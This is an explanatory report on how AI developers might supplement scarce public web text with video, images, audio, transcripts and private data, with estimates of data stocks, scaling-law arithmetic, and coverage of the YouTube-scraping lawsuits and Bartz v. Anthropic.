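# Video, images, audio and private data as AI training sources beyond public web text

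## Why developers look beyond public web text, and how other data is made usable

A language model is a program that predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Developers train it in two stages. In pretraining, they run a very large general-purpose dataset through the model in batches. After each batch, they adjust the model's parameters, the numbers (often billions of them) that determine its output, to improve its predictions slightly. The data needs no labels, because the text itself contains the right answer. In post-training, developers refine the model with more specialised material. Nearly all of the human-written text used in training is used in pretraining, and developers have taken most of it from the public web.

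Developers measure text in tokens. A program called a tokeniser splits the text into common words and fragments of words and gives each one a number, and the model works only with those numbers. In English, a token is about 0.8 of a word, so a novel of 100,000 words is about 125,000 tokens.

The supply of public web text is finite. *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues, June 2024), written with the research group Epoch AI, estimated the "effective stock" of public human-written text at about 300 trillion tokens, with a 90% confidence interval of 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion. It projected that if trends in the field held, language models would fully use this stock between 2026 and 2032. A single training run would then need a dataset as large as the whole stock, and larger runs would have no more public human-written text to add.

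### Why more computation needs more text

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) found that, to make the best use of additional computation, developers should increase model size and training data in equal proportion. The paper calls this compute-optimal training and bases the finding on more than 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters. Advice from 2020 had favoured model size, recommending a model 5.5 times larger and a dataset only 1.8 times larger for a tenfold increase in computation. The earlier experiments had used one learning-rate schedule (the plan by which training takes smaller and smaller steps) for runs of every length. That made the shorter runs look worse than they needed to and, Hoffmann and colleagues argue, skewed the advice towards model size.

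They then tested the prediction by training a large model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. The smaller model beat Gopher on a wide range of tasks. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Chinchilla averaged 67.5%, more than seven points higher than Gopher.

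The arithmetic behind the rule is short. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the model's prediction error, or loss, with the formula

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

where N is the number of parameters and D the number of tokens. E is the error that no model could remove, since text is partly unpredictable. The other two terms shrink as the model and the dataset grow. Training takes about C = 6ND arithmetic operations, and for a fixed C the loss is lowest where αA/N^α equals βB/D^β. The two exponents turn out to be nearly equal, and in that case the condition reduces to (D/N)^α = B/A, which is the same ratio of tokens to parameters at every budget. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) works through the numbers: with α at about 0.35, B has to be about 2.85 times A to give 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio at which Hoffmann and colleagues trained Chinchilla and now the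 usual rule of thumb.

If D = 20N, then C = 0.3D², so a hundredfold increase in computation requires about ten times as much text. Under the 2020 advice, it would have required little more than three times as much, and a shortage would have been much further off.

Developers often go well past 20 tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives roughly 1,900 for the smallest version of Meta's Llama 3, which has 8 billion parameters. They do this because a small model trained on a great deal of data is cheaper to run each time someone uses it. At a fixed budget, training at five times the optimal ratio takes √5, or about 2.2, times as much data. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that this policy would use up the stock by 2027.

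The opposite policy, undertraining, keeps the dataset fixed and enlarges only the model. They estimate that it could deliver gains equivalent to up to two more orders of magnitude of computation before it levels off. The gains level off because the dataset size D is fixed, so the term B/D^β in the formula stays constant however large the model becomes.

### What the 300 trillion tokens consist of

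The stock of a kind of data is the total amount that exists. In their full paper, a rewrite of one from 2022, Villalobos and colleagues used the size of Google's index to approximate the stock of public text. They estimated that the index holds about 250 billion pages, with about 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token. These central values give about 440 trillion tokens. A simulation that accounts for the uncertainty in each value gives a median of 510 trillion, with a 95% interval from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion.

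Villalobos and colleagues adjust the figure of 510 trillion tokens twice to estimate the effective stock. First, they judged from published filtering experiments that developers could use between 10% and 40% of web text, after removing duplicates, without significant loss of performance. Second, they allowed for training a model on the same text several times. Experiments by Muennighoff and colleagues in 2023 suggested that repetition could at most make a dataset worth 3 to 15 times its size, but Villalobos and colleagues lowered the upper figure to 5 because 15 would take an impractical number of passes. As a rough illustration, a fifth of 510 trillion is about 100 trillion tokens, and a threefold gain from repetition raises that to 300 trillion. The headline number is therefore much larger than the amount of distinct text, because it includes the gain from repetition.

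Repeating data can also harm a model. *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* (2026) builds on an earlier controlled study in which repeating a small fraction of the training data made the model worse at predicting new text. The multiplier presumably depends on repeating the whole dataset evenly, so developers cannot count on it where their filters have missed duplicates.

Corrections like these have changed the forecast substantially before, and another could change it again. According to the 2022 version, developers would use up the stock of high-quality text, about 10 trillion tokens, by 2024. Later work showed that carefully filtered web pages could outperform collections of books and papers, which raised the estimate fivefold, and the findings on repetition raised it again by a factor of two to five.

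Demand is easier to project. Llama 3 was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 2024, and Villalobos and colleagues found that the datasets of notable language models had been growing about 2.4 times a year. At that rate, 15 trillion tokens would become 300 trillion in about three and a half years, close to their median date of 2028. Other Epoch AI counts show faster growth, including one of 3.7 times a year. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that the amount of text on the web grows by no more than 10% a year.

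In *AI in 2030* (September 2025), Epoch AI again put the stock of public text at 100 trillion to 1,000 trillion tokens, and said developers could plausibly exhaust it before 2027. The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), still cites a window of 2026 to 2032 for running out.

According to Stanford HAI, leading researchers have publicly claimed that good text has already run out, a state they call "peak data". *Internal Data Repetition Destroys Language Models* opens by stating the same claim as fact, but it takes the claim from earlier work and itself measures the harm from repeated documents. The claims also seem to concern only the best-filtered text, not the whole effective stock of 300 trillion tokens. Where developers have published figures, leading models train on tens of trillions of tokens, well short of that stock. Outsiders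 cannot settle the matter because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer publish dataset sizes for several of their largest models.

Developers can look for other data before usable public web text runs out. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) suggests that the supply of images, sound and especially video may last longer than that of text, but adds that people may not produce even these fast enough. Developers can train on such material directly, extract the words from speech and scanned pages, or obtain text that is not public.

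### Training directly on images, video and sound

Direct training on data other than text requires a tokeniser for that data. A common design for images comes from the Vision Transformer, which Google researchers introduced in 2020. It divides an image into a grid of square patches. An image of 224 by 224 pixels, with patches of 16 by 16, gives 14 rows of 14, or 196 patches. Each patch is a list of 768 numbers, three colour values for each of its 256 pixels. The network converts that list into a vector, like those that represent words in a language model, and adds information about the patch's position in the image. Systems that combine images with language usually run the patches through a separate image network first, then convert its output to the vector size that the language model uses, so that images and text can form one sequence.

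This works well when the picture is only an input. Many such systems are trained to predict only text, such as a caption or an answer, with the image as context. If developers want the model to predict images as it predicts words, they generally need a fixed vocabulary of image tokens. They get one by training a codebook, a list of several thousand reference vectors. An encoder compresses the picture into a small grid and replaces each cell with the number of the nearest codebook entry. A decoder can then rebuild the picture from those numbers, with some loss of fine detail. Meta's 2024 Chameleon model turned a 512-by-512-pixel image into 1,024 tokens this way.

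For video, the simplest method is to take frames at intervals, often one a second, and treat each as a picture. Other tokenisers cut the clip into blocks that span several frames, so that a token can capture movement. For audio, the program divides a recording into short slices. It then either passes them to an audio network as continuous values or matches them against codebooks many times for each second of sound.

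The resulting token counts depend heavily on the design. Halving the width of the patches quadruples the number of tokens from the same photograph without adding any information. Researchers who compare images with text therefore use a token equivalent, an estimate of how many text tokens an image or a second of video counts for. Villalobos and colleagues assumed about 30 for either, but this figure does not measure how much a language model would learn from them.

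### Turning speech and printed pages into text

Transcription avoids the problem by producing ordinary text. The best-known tool for speech is Whisper, which OpenAI released in 2022. According to press reports, the company used it to collect training text from YouTube videos.

Whisper cuts a recording into 30-second segments, pads the last one with silence, and processes them one at a time. For each segment, it computes a spectrogram, a chart of how strong the sound is at each pitch over time. In the original version, the chart has 80 bands of pitch and a new column every hundredth of a second, or 3,000 columns per segment. An encoder network condenses these to 1,500 vectors, each of which carries information about the sounds around it. A decoder network then writes the transcript one token at a time, using the encoder's vectors and the words it has already written. Special tokens at the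 start set the language and determine whether the output is a transcript or an English translation.

OpenAI trained the system on 680,000 hours of internet audio that already had transcripts. The transcripts varied in quality, and the researchers tried to filter out those produced by other speech-recognition programs. Because the decoder is in effect a small language model, it sometimes produces fluent sentences that nobody spoke, especially during silence. A developer who transcribes at scale will end up with some of these sentences in the training data. An hour of speech at an ordinary pace of 150 words a minute yields about 11,000 tokens.

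Optical character recognition is the equivalent for printed pages. A conventional program straightens the scan, separates ink from paper, finds the columns and lines, and passes each line to a network that outputs the most likely characters. A language model or dictionary can help where the shapes are ambiguous, as with "rn" and "m". Newer systems process the whole page at once and output its contents, including tables and formulas, in reading order. They use an image encoder and a text decoder arranged much as in Whisper.

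PDF files come in two kinds that need different treatment. A PDF exported from a word processor usually already contains the characters and their positions on the page, and the hard part is putting columns, footnotes and running headers in a sensible order. A scanned PDF contains only images of pages, so developers have to extract the text with optical character recognition.

Developers evidently consider old printed books worth the effort of obtaining. Landymore (2026) reported in *AI Companies Are Buying Antique Books, Ingesting Their Contents to Train Models* that AI companies are quietly buying old books, some extremely rare, and destroying them after ingesting the contents.

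### Text that needs access and not conversion

Messages, emails, company records and posts behind a login are already text, so they need only the usual cleaning before an ordinary tokeniser can process them. The obstacle is permission. Villalobos and colleagues doubted in 2024 that developers would use such data at scale. They argued that doing so would gravely violate the privacy of people who wrote it without expecting anyone to train a model on it, and would probably lead to lawsuits. They also judged social media posts to be of lower quality than web pages. Several competing companies hold the material, so no single training run is likely to draw on all of it.

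Some data owners will sell access. Stanford HAI describes a broader shift to proprietary sources. One example it gives is a licence that has let Amazon train on *New York Times* content since May 2025.

In the loss formula, a transcript or a private email adds to D just as a web page does. It may be badly transcribed, dull, or a copy of something already on the web, but it is text, and the experiments behind the 20-to-1 rule used text. Images, video and sound add tokens of another kind, and those experiments did not measure what such tokens contribute to a model's ability with language.

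The substitution rate is the number of extra text tokens that would improve a model's text ability as much as one non-text token does. Suppose a developer has 300 trillion tokens of text and adds 300 trillion tokens of video. At a substitution rate of 1, the video is equivalent to doubling the text, which supports four times the computation. At 0.1, it is equivalent to 10% more text, which supports about 21% more computation. At zero, the video does not improve text ability, and the rate could be negative if the two kinds of data compete for the model's capacity.

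Estimates of how much non-text data exists do not show whether training on it would make models better at text. Epoch AI has suggested that non-text data could triple what is available for training. Its later report, *AI in 2030*, suggests that such data could multiply the public stock by ten or more, provided that training on it brings commensurate improvements in valuable capabilities. A model that became much better at understanding video might meet that condition without getting any better at text.

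## Estimates of how much video, image, audio and private data exists

Epoch AI's researchers have given three different estimates of how much non-text data could add to the supply of training data. In June 2024, Villalobos and colleagues put images at the equivalent of 300 trillion text tokens and video at 1,350 trillion, and judged this too little to prevent a shortage. In August 2024, Epoch AI suggested that non-text data could triple the supply, based on a smaller total of about 400 trillion tokens for images and video together. In September 2025, Epoch AI's *AI in 2030* put the increase at tenfold.

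The larger of the two 2024 totals thus came with the gloomier conclusion. Part of the reason is that Villalobos and colleagues were asking how long the data would last, and demand grows so fast that even a large addition does not last long. Suppose the largest training dataset grows by a factor g each year, and a new source makes the stock k times as large. Developers use up the larger stock once their datasets have grown by a further factor of k. That takes t years, where g^t = k, so

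t = ln k / ln g

If training datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 a year, the rate in the June 2024 paper, doubling the stock of data delays running out by a little over nine months, tripling it by 15 months, and increasing it tenfold by 2.6 years. At the factor of 2.7 a year in *AI in 2030*, a tenfold increase adds 2.3 years. Adding 1,650 trillion tokens of images and video to 510 trillion tokens of raw web text makes the stock about four times as large, which adds about 20 months at the slower growth rate.

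The formula assumes steady growth. Epoch AI thinks the use of human-made data may grow more slowly, because training models to reason requires much less of it. If datasets grew by a factor of only 1.5 each year, a tenfold increase in the data supply would last nearly six years.

### What an image or a second of video counts for

For its August 2024 estimate, Epoch AI assumed that the internet holds about 10 trillion images and 10 trillion seconds of video. The image count is probably too high for public data, because it comes from an industry estimate that people take about a trillion photographs a year, and many of those stay on people's phones.

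The token equivalent is the bigger source of uncertainty. Epoch AI's central guess is 22 text tokens for each image and each second of video. This is based on a 2024 tokeniser that encodes a 256 by 256 pixel image as 32 tokens, each chosen from a codebook of 2,048 entries. Each image token takes 11 bits to specify, while a text token from a typical vocabulary of about 65,000 takes 16, so the image is equivalent to 32 × 11/16, or 22, text tokens. That is 44 bytes, so the decoder has to fill in much of the detail from what it has learned about images in general.

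Other methods give very different estimates. A 2020 experiment found that a 32-by-32-pixel picture, the size of a small icon, adds about as much information to its caption as two or three words, and Epoch AI took 2 tokens as its lower limit. A 2023 tokeniser uses 256 tokens per image from a much larger codebook, equivalent to about 290, which Epoch AI took as its upper limit. Meta's Chameleon uses 1,024 tokens per image, but Epoch AI excluded that figure because the other evidence suggested a lower one.

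The table applies each value to the same 20 trillion images and seconds of video, and adds the result to 500 trillion tokens of text. The last column assumes that datasets grow by a factor of 2.4 each year.

| Tokens per image or second | Images and video, in trillions of tokens | Size of combined stock relative to text alone | Extra time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (Epoch AI's lower limit) | 40 | 1.1 times | 1 month |
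| 22 (central guess) | 440 | 1.9 times | 9 months |
| 290 (upper limit) | 5,800 | 12.6 times | 2.9 years |
| 1,024 (Chameleon) | 20,480 | 42 times | 4.3 years |

Epoch AI's central values double the stock rather than triple it, even with the 50 to 100 trillion tokens it allows for audio. To triple the stock, images and video would each have to match the 500 trillion tokens of text, which would require about 50 tokens per item. A tenfold increase would require about 225 tokens per item, close to the 255 that OpenAI charged in June 2024 for processing a 512-by-512-pixel image. *AI in 2030* bases its tenfold figure on "existing tokenisation schemes", so a tokeniser that uses more tokens per item could account for the whole increase without any additional images or video.

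This makes token counts a poor measure of supply. Epoch AI expects tokenisers to become more efficient, and each improvement will reduce the number of tokens in the same photograph. The estimated stock would then shrink without any change in the pictures themselves. Only experiments can show whether a model learns as much language from a visual token as from a text token.

In the central total, a second of video counts for as much as a photograph, which may be too much. Epoch AI notes that a high-resolution photograph takes up about 2 megabytes and an hour of video about 1 gigabyte, or 0.28 megabytes a second. By file size, a second of video holds about a seventh as much data as a photograph. Counting it as 3 tokens would reduce the central total from 440 trillion tokens to about 250 trillion.

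The June 2024 estimate of 1,350 trillion tokens for video doesn't match its stated token rate. Villalobos and colleagues started from YouTube's statement that users upload 500 hours of video every minute, which comes to about 9.5 trillion seconds over ten years. They then divided by 7%, YouTube's share of internet traffic, to cover the rest of the web. At their stated rate of 30 tokens a second, the result should be about 4,050 trillion tokens. The published figure matches a rate of 10 tokens a second.

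Dividing by the 7% traffic share affects the estimate more than the slip does, because it multiplies the amount of video by about 14. In August 2024, Epoch AI used the same share to argue instead that the whole internet probably does not hold much more video than YouTube. The August interpretation seems safer because traffic reflects how much people watch. A film service with a small catalogue and a large audience has a lot of traffic but little video.

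More video could also be recorded. Villalobos and colleagues calculated that if all 7 billion image sensors made in 2020 recorded continuously, they would produce over a thousand times the web's current stock in a year, though most of the footage would presumably show very little activity.

### How much text YouTube's speech would yield

The amount of text that transcription could add depends on the total length of the videos, which YouTube does not publish.

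McGrady, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Dialing for Videos*, estimated the number of videos on YouTube from outside the company. Every YouTube video has an 11-character identifier in its web address. The researchers tried random identifiers and recorded how often they found a video. According to the technology site TechSpot, they needed more than 18 trillion attempts to find just over 10,000 videos. Multiplying the success rate by the number of possible identifiers gives an estimate of about 10 billion videos at the end of 2022.

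The same group now uses a faster method, which *TubeStats and TokStats* (Zheng, Keeney and colleagues, 2026) describes. It exploits a quirk in YouTube's search engine, which can find a video from the part of its identifier before a hyphen. McGrady, Zheng and Zuckerman used this method to collect 246,381 random videos for *One Platform, Four Languages* (2025), which cites a total of nearly 15 billion public videos by June 2024.

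Epoch AI uses figures from this line of research, 14 billion YouTube videos with a mean length of 615 seconds, which give a total of about 2.4 billion hours. People speak at 100 to 160 words a minute, or 7,500 to 12,000 tokens an hour. At 10,000 tokens an hour, YouTube would yield about 24 trillion tokens if someone were speaking throughout every video.

A more recent estimate gives nearly the same ceiling. The research firm Omdia put YouTube at 29 billion videos and 280,000 years of footage at the end of 2025, according to Cyprus Mail's *YouTube expected to reach 30 billion videos by early 2026* (2026). That is 2.45 billion hours, or almost 25 trillion tokens. The number of videos had roughly doubled since mid-2024, but the estimated hours had barely changed. Different methods may explain some of this. Another reason is that most new videos are short. The broadcasting trade body IBC reported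 Omdia's finding that Shorts, vertical clips of up to three minutes, make up over 90% of new uploads.

Even at this ceiling, YouTube's speech would add less than 5% to the 510 trillion tokens of raw web text. If datasets keep growing at their current rate, it would postpone a shortage by about three weeks. The speech would still contain more tokens than Llama 3's whole dataset.

The real yield must be much lower, since many videos contain little or no speech. McGrady and colleagues note that YouTube holds a great deal of music, in music videos and in the background of others. The Initiative for Digital Public Infrastructure, the research group behind *Dialing for Videos*, watched a subsample of the study's videos. Its summary, *5 Main Takeaways from Randomly Sampling YouTube*, reports that nearly 30% were about video games, some with no apparent narration. The group also found clips made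 from still photographs and barely audible ceremony recordings a few seconds long.

Even when a video contains speech, software may struggle to understand it. In the 2025 study, Whisper labelled 92,851 videos as English. The researchers had people check a sample of its labels, and set a minimum confidence score at which at least three quarters were right. Only 36% of the videos labelled English reached that score, which the researchers suggest may be because of accents, switching between languages and music. The other 64% may still contain speech, but a developer would have reason to distrust their transcripts.

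These percentages are shares of videos, but the ceiling depends on total hours. The English videos in the 2025 study had a median length of 119 seconds and a mean of 635, because a few are very long. About 12% run for more than 20 minutes, and the published distribution of lengths implies that these make up more than half of the total running time. The yield therefore depends mostly on how many of the long videos are lectures or other usable speech, rather than content such as ten-hour loops of rain sounds. The samples do not show how much of YouTube's running time is talk.

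As a rough illustration, suppose that half the hours are speech and that developers keep 10% to 40% of the transcripts, the range Villalobos and colleagues accepted for web text. That leaves 1 to 5 trillion tokens. Some of this would duplicate existing text, since people re-upload others' videos and read from scripts already online.

### Sound as audio tokens and as transcript

Epoch AI estimates that the internet holds 500 billion to 1 trillion seconds of public audio, excluding audio that only repeats a video's soundtrack or an existing text. Podcasts are the main source. One index lists 143 million episodes, which at an average of 40 minutes come to about 350 billion seconds. Spotify's 100 million songs add only about 24 billion seconds.

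Compression software can store a second of sound in under 1,500 bits, or just under 100 tokens at 16 bits per text token. On that basis, Epoch AI estimates that public audio amounts to 50 to 100 trillion tokens. A second of speech yields only about 3 tokens when transcribed, so transcripts of the same recordings would total 1.5 to 3 trillion tokens if all the audio were speech.

More than 95% of the audio tokens therefore represent something other than the words, such as the speaker's voice, tone, music and background noise. This extra information is valuable for a voice assistant, but the smaller figure is the relevant one for a developer who wants only more text.

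Epoch AI also miscalculates how many tokens of text a year's podcasts would yield. It multiplies 30 million podcasts by 10 minutes each and 3 tokens a second and gets 2.7 billion tokens, but the product is 54 billion. Even the corrected figure is only about 0.01% of the text on the indexed web.

Private speech may be far more plentiful. Epoch AI puts WhatsApp voice notes at 7 billion a year, or between 100 billion and 1 trillion seconds of speech. But WhatsApp users were already sending about 100 billion messages a day in 2020, so only about one message in 5,000 would be a voice note. Seven billion looks more like a daily figure. If it is, voice notes would yield between 100 trillion and 1,000 trillion tokens of transcript a year, far more than YouTube has accumulated since it began.

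### Private text

Villalobos and colleagues estimated the text on closed platforms by multiplying the number of posts on a few large sites by the average post length. They then divided each site's total by its share of web traffic to estimate the total for all such platforms. They included Reddit, which is public, as a check. The last column below shows the same calculation redone from their stated inputs, using the midpoint of their range for Instagram post length. Amounts are in trillions of tokens.

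| Platform | Text held | Share of traffic | Implied total, as published | Implied total, recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 100 | 3.6% | 3,000 | 1,900 |
| Instagram | 8 | 1.5% | 580 | 280 |
| Twitter | 17 | 1.3% | 1,370 | 920 |
| Reddit | 0.6 | 0.44% | 140 | 8 |
| Geometric mean | | | 760 | 250 |

The published mean is three times the recalculated one, mostly because of Reddit. The paper's daily post and comment counts for Reddit amount to about 5 billion tokens a year, not the stated 75 billion, so either the daily counts or the yearly total must be wrong. Villalobos and colleagues claim accuracy only to within a factor of ten, and 250 trillion is inside that margin. Still, the four rows estimate the same quantity, and the published estimates differ by a factor of 20, so the amount of text is evidently not proportional to traffic.

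The estimate for messaging uses the 100 billion messages a day that Meta's apps handled in 2020 and an average of 5.66 words per message, from a study of 6 million WhatsApp messages. That average was converted to 4.5 tokens, but at 0.8 of a word per token it should be about 7. The correction raises the flow from 165 trillion to roughly 260 trillion tokens a year. At that rate, the quadrillion (1,000 trillion) tokens given as the minimum for the stock would take about four years to accumulate.

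Email could contain even more text. People receive over 300 billion emails a day. Villalobos and colleagues assumed that 10% of these are unique and contain 50 words on average, which gives 625 trillion tokens. That total covers a single year, whereas their estimate for closed platforms, which they call comparable, covers about a decade. Ten years of email would be more than 6 quadrillion tokens, more than all the other text they count. The result depends heavily on the 10% figure, which is a guess, and on how much old email people have kept.

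They start with an upper estimate of a quadrillion tokens for the indexed web and add a quadrillion each for platforms and messaging, leaving out email. They calculate that the resulting 3 quadrillion tokens would delay a shortage by about a year and a half. The delay formula gives similar results. Tripling the stock delays the shortage by 15 months, and going from their median estimate of 510 trillion tokens for the indexed web to 3 quadrillion delays it by two years. Adding ten years of email would triple the stock again, for another 15 months.

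These delays assume that a developer could use all of the data. Villalobos and colleagues doubted this because of privacy, quality and the fact that the data is split among rival companies, but they did not lower their total to account for any of these. If quality filters kept 10% to 40% of private text, as they do for web pages, 2 quadrillion tokens would shrink to between 200 trillion and 800 trillion. Filters may well keep a smaller share of chat messages than of web pages.

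Privacy is a technical barrier as well as a legal one. WhatsApp encrypts messages from one user's device to the other's, so Meta cannot read them as they pass through its servers. Meta owns Facebook and Instagram as well as the messaging apps in the estimate, so most of the private text that Villalobos and colleagues counted directly is on its services. Its competitors would need permission from both Meta and its users to train on any of that text.

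## Reports, court cases and company policies on what developers have used

In April 2024, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos and used the text to train GPT-4. ITC.ua's *OpenAI transcribed over a million hours of YouTube videos for GPT-4 training* summarises the report. According to the report, OpenAI ran out of useful data in 2021, after training on code from GitHub, databases of chess moves and schoolwork from the study site Quizlet. It considered using podcasts and audiobooks as well as YouTube. Its researchers built Whisper to do the transcription, and its president, Greg Brockman, helped collect the videos.

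OpenAI had presumably run out of text that it had collected and considered good enough. The shortage can't have extended to the whole web, because OpenAI had trained GPT-3, from the generation before GPT-4, on 300 billion tokens, a thousandth of the effective stock that Villalobos and colleagues later estimated.

The account rests mostly on people whom the *Times* did not name. Some employees discussed whether transcription might break YouTube's rules, according to "knowledgeable sources" cited by Mezha.Media. Fortune (2024) and many other outlets repeated the story, but they relied on the same report and so do not confirm it independently. OpenAI neither confirmed nor denied the figure. It told the *Times* that it curates a unique dataset for each model. According to ITC.ua, the company knew that the practice was legally questionable but considered it fair use, the exception in US copyright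 law that allows some uses without permission.

A few days before the report, YouTube's chief executive, Neal Mohan, told Bloomberg that transcribing videos for AI training would be a "clear violation" of the platform's policies, according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Reportedly Transcribed 1 Million Hours of YouTube Videos to Train GPT-4*.

The *Times*'s sources said that Google had transcribed YouTube videos too. TweakTown's *OpenAI reportedly trained its best AI model on a million hours* calls this another clear violation of YouTube's terms. But Google owns YouTube and told the *Times* that its agreements with creators allow it to train on some of their content. In June 2025, YouTube confirmed to CNBC that Google trains AI models on a subset of its videos. The *Times* also had recordings of internal Meta meetings in which staff discussed buying the publisher Simon & Schuster and gathering copyrighted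 material at the risk of lawsuits. The recordings are good evidence of what Meta considered, but don't establish what it trained on.

A million hours of continuous speech comes to about 10 billion tokens when transcribed. Epoch AI infers that OpenAI trained GPT-4 on roughly 13 trillion tokens, so the transcripts would make up less than 0.1% of the total. They would cover about 0.04% of YouTube's running time.

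Such a small source could still be useful. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 lists only 3 billion tokens of Wikipedia, but the company trained the model on them more than three times because it considered them better than ordinary web pages. Videos contain a lot of unscripted conversation, which is scarce in edited text. They also explain things that people more often show than write down, such as how to free a stuck bolt on a particular car. It is unknown how much the transcripts helped GPT-4, because OpenAI has not published a comparison with and without them.

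There is better evidence for the use of a smaller set of YouTube transcripts. In 2020, the research group EleutherAI released the Pile, an open collection of training text that includes 3.7 gigabytes of YouTube subtitles, or about a billion tokens. The news site Proof News reported in 2024 that the subtitles came from 173,536 videos, and that Apple, Nvidia, Anthropic and Salesforce had trained models on the Pile. Some of these companies had named the Pile in their own research papers, so the finding does not depend on unnamed sources.

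### Lawsuits over downloading from YouTube

In 2026, YouTube creators sued several AI developers for downloading their videos. The most active plaintiff is Ted Entertainment, the company behind the channel h3h3 Productions, which has filed its suits with two makers of golf videos.

The suits rely on section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), a 1998 US law against breaking digital locks on copyrighted works. Loeb & Loeb's *UMG Records v. Uncharted Labs, Inc* (2026), a law firm's note on a similar case against the music generator Udio, distinguishes access controls, which keep people from reaching a work, from copy controls, which keep them from copying a work they can already reach. The claim depends on this distinction because the law bans trafficking in tools that break either kind of lock, but bans the act of breaking a lock only for access controls.

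For creators, this claim has advantages over an ordinary copyright suit. In the US, owners of American works generally have to register them before suing for infringement. Ted Entertainment (2026) points out in its complaint against Snap that most YouTube videos are unregistered and that section 1201 has no such requirement. The claim also concerns how a developer obtained the videos, so the argument that training is fair use does not directly answer it. The law provides for damages of $200 to $2,500 per act of circumvention, so a million downloads would cost at least $200 million if a court counted every video separately.

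The main lock at issue is YouTube's "rolling cipher". When someone opens a video, YouTube sends the player a scrambled code that the player must unscramble before it can fetch the file properly. YouTube changes the scrambling often, so a download tool must either work out each new version or run YouTube's own unscrambling program.

NVIDIA (2026) argued in its motion to dismiss that this technology is a copy control. It said the creators allege only unauthorised access to data files, which they confuse with unauthorised access to works. Ted Entertainment answered, in a brief against OpenAI (2026), that permission to stream a video is not permission to obtain the underlying file. The dispute is about whether "access to a work" means being able to watch it or being able to get the file, so both sides can describe the technology accurately and still disagree.

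The creators' claim does require a technical barrier of some kind. A New York court dismissed the publisher Ziff Davis's section 1201 claim against OpenAI for ignoring robots.txt, a file in which a website asks crawlers to stay away. The judge compared the file to a sign that asks people to "keep off the grass" (Sookman, 2025, *Ziff Davis v. OpenAI*). A crawler can ignore such a request without bypassing any technical barrier. NVIDIA argues that YouTube's terms of service are not a technical barrier either, so the breach that Mohan complained of would probably not be enough by itself to support the claim.

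Judges let the claim go ahead in at least six cases in 2026.

| Defendant | Kind of product | Court | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Udio | Music generator | New York | April 15 |
| Suno | Music generator | Massachusetts | August 18 |
| Snap | Video generator | California | August 19 |
| ByteDance | Video generator | California | October 2 |
| Apple | Video generator | California | October 9 |
| Runway | Video generator | New York | Autumn |

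Record companies brought the first cases, which concerned music. Bloomberg Law's *Sony Copyright Suit Survives AI Music Generator’s Dismissal Bid* (2026) reports that Judge Alvin Hellerstein found Sony's allegations against Udio sufficient. In the Suno case in Massachusetts, Judge Saylor (2026) allowed record companies to add the claim to an existing suit, over Suno's objection that YouTube's measure only inhibits copying.

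Rulings against Snap, ByteDance and Apple in the creators' own cases followed within weeks, as MediaPost's *Judge Sides Against Snap In Scraping Battle* (2026), *ByteDance Must Face Suit Over Scraping* (2026) and *Apple Must Face Suit Over YouTube Scraping* (2026) report. Apple had argued that the creators were suing under the wrong part of the law, according to Law360's *Apple Says YouTube AI Scraping Suit Fails Under DMCA*. Law360's *ByteDance Can't Shake YouTubers' AI Video Copyright Suit* reports that the judge in that case found it plausible that ByteDance had circumvented at least some of YouTube's protections.

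At this stage, a judge assumes the plaintiffs' factual allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a violation, so none of these rulings is a finding of liability. Law360's *Runway AI Must Face Video Scraping DMCA Suit, Judge Says* describes the allegations against Runway as sufficient "at this point", and Chambers' *DMCA Section 1201 Claims* notes that courts have left the final decision about the rolling cipher to a later stage.

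An appeal may settle part of the question sooner. Yout, a site that lets people save YouTube videos, sued the record industry's trade body in 2020 to establish that its service is legal. It lost in a Connecticut court in 2022 and appealed, arguing that anyone with a browser can already reach the videos (Van der Sar, 2025, *Yout and RIAA Clash in Court Over YouTube’s Alleged Copyright Barriers*). Hellerstein invited the parties in the Udio case to tell him when the appeals court rules (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, 2026, *Judge Hellerstein denies Udio’s motion to dismiss DMCA anti-circumvention claim*). The appeals court's ruling would bind the New York judges in the Udio and Runway cases, but not the judges in California or Massachusetts.

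OpenAI's motion to dismiss the suit over Sora, its video generator, is due for a hearing on December 17, 2026. That suit does not concern the GPT-4 transcripts. AI Law Wiki's *Ted Entertainment Sues OpenAI, Apple, Amazon* (2026) reports that the plaintiffs found their videos in several research datasets, including between 155 and 283 of them in one called Panda-70M. A video's presence in a dataset is evidence that researchers selected it, but a plaintiff still has to connect the dataset to the company. Law360's *Amazon Says YouTubers' DMCA Suit Rests On 'Guesswork'* reports that Amazon calls the allegations against it "entirely speculative" because they lack that connection. If the cases continue, the plaintiffs can demand internal records, which would be much better evidence of what the companies used.

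All six rulings concern music or video generators, so the judges did not decide whether a language-model developer may transcribe speech. But a developer that runs Whisper on YouTube videos has to obtain the audio first, so it would probably face the same claim.

### Scanned books and PDFs

Court records give more detail about printed books. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, authors sued the developer of the Claude models, and Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 on evidence that included the company's internal documents. Anthropic had bought millions of printed books, many second-hand, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. Alsup held that the scanning was fair use because each scan replaced a copy Anthropic had paid for, and that training on the books was also fair use.

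He did not extend this to the more than seven million pirated copies that Anthropic had also downloaded to build a permanent library. The company later agreed to settle the case for $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works. The settlement concerned how Anthropic acquired the books, much as the YouTube suits concern how developers acquired videos.

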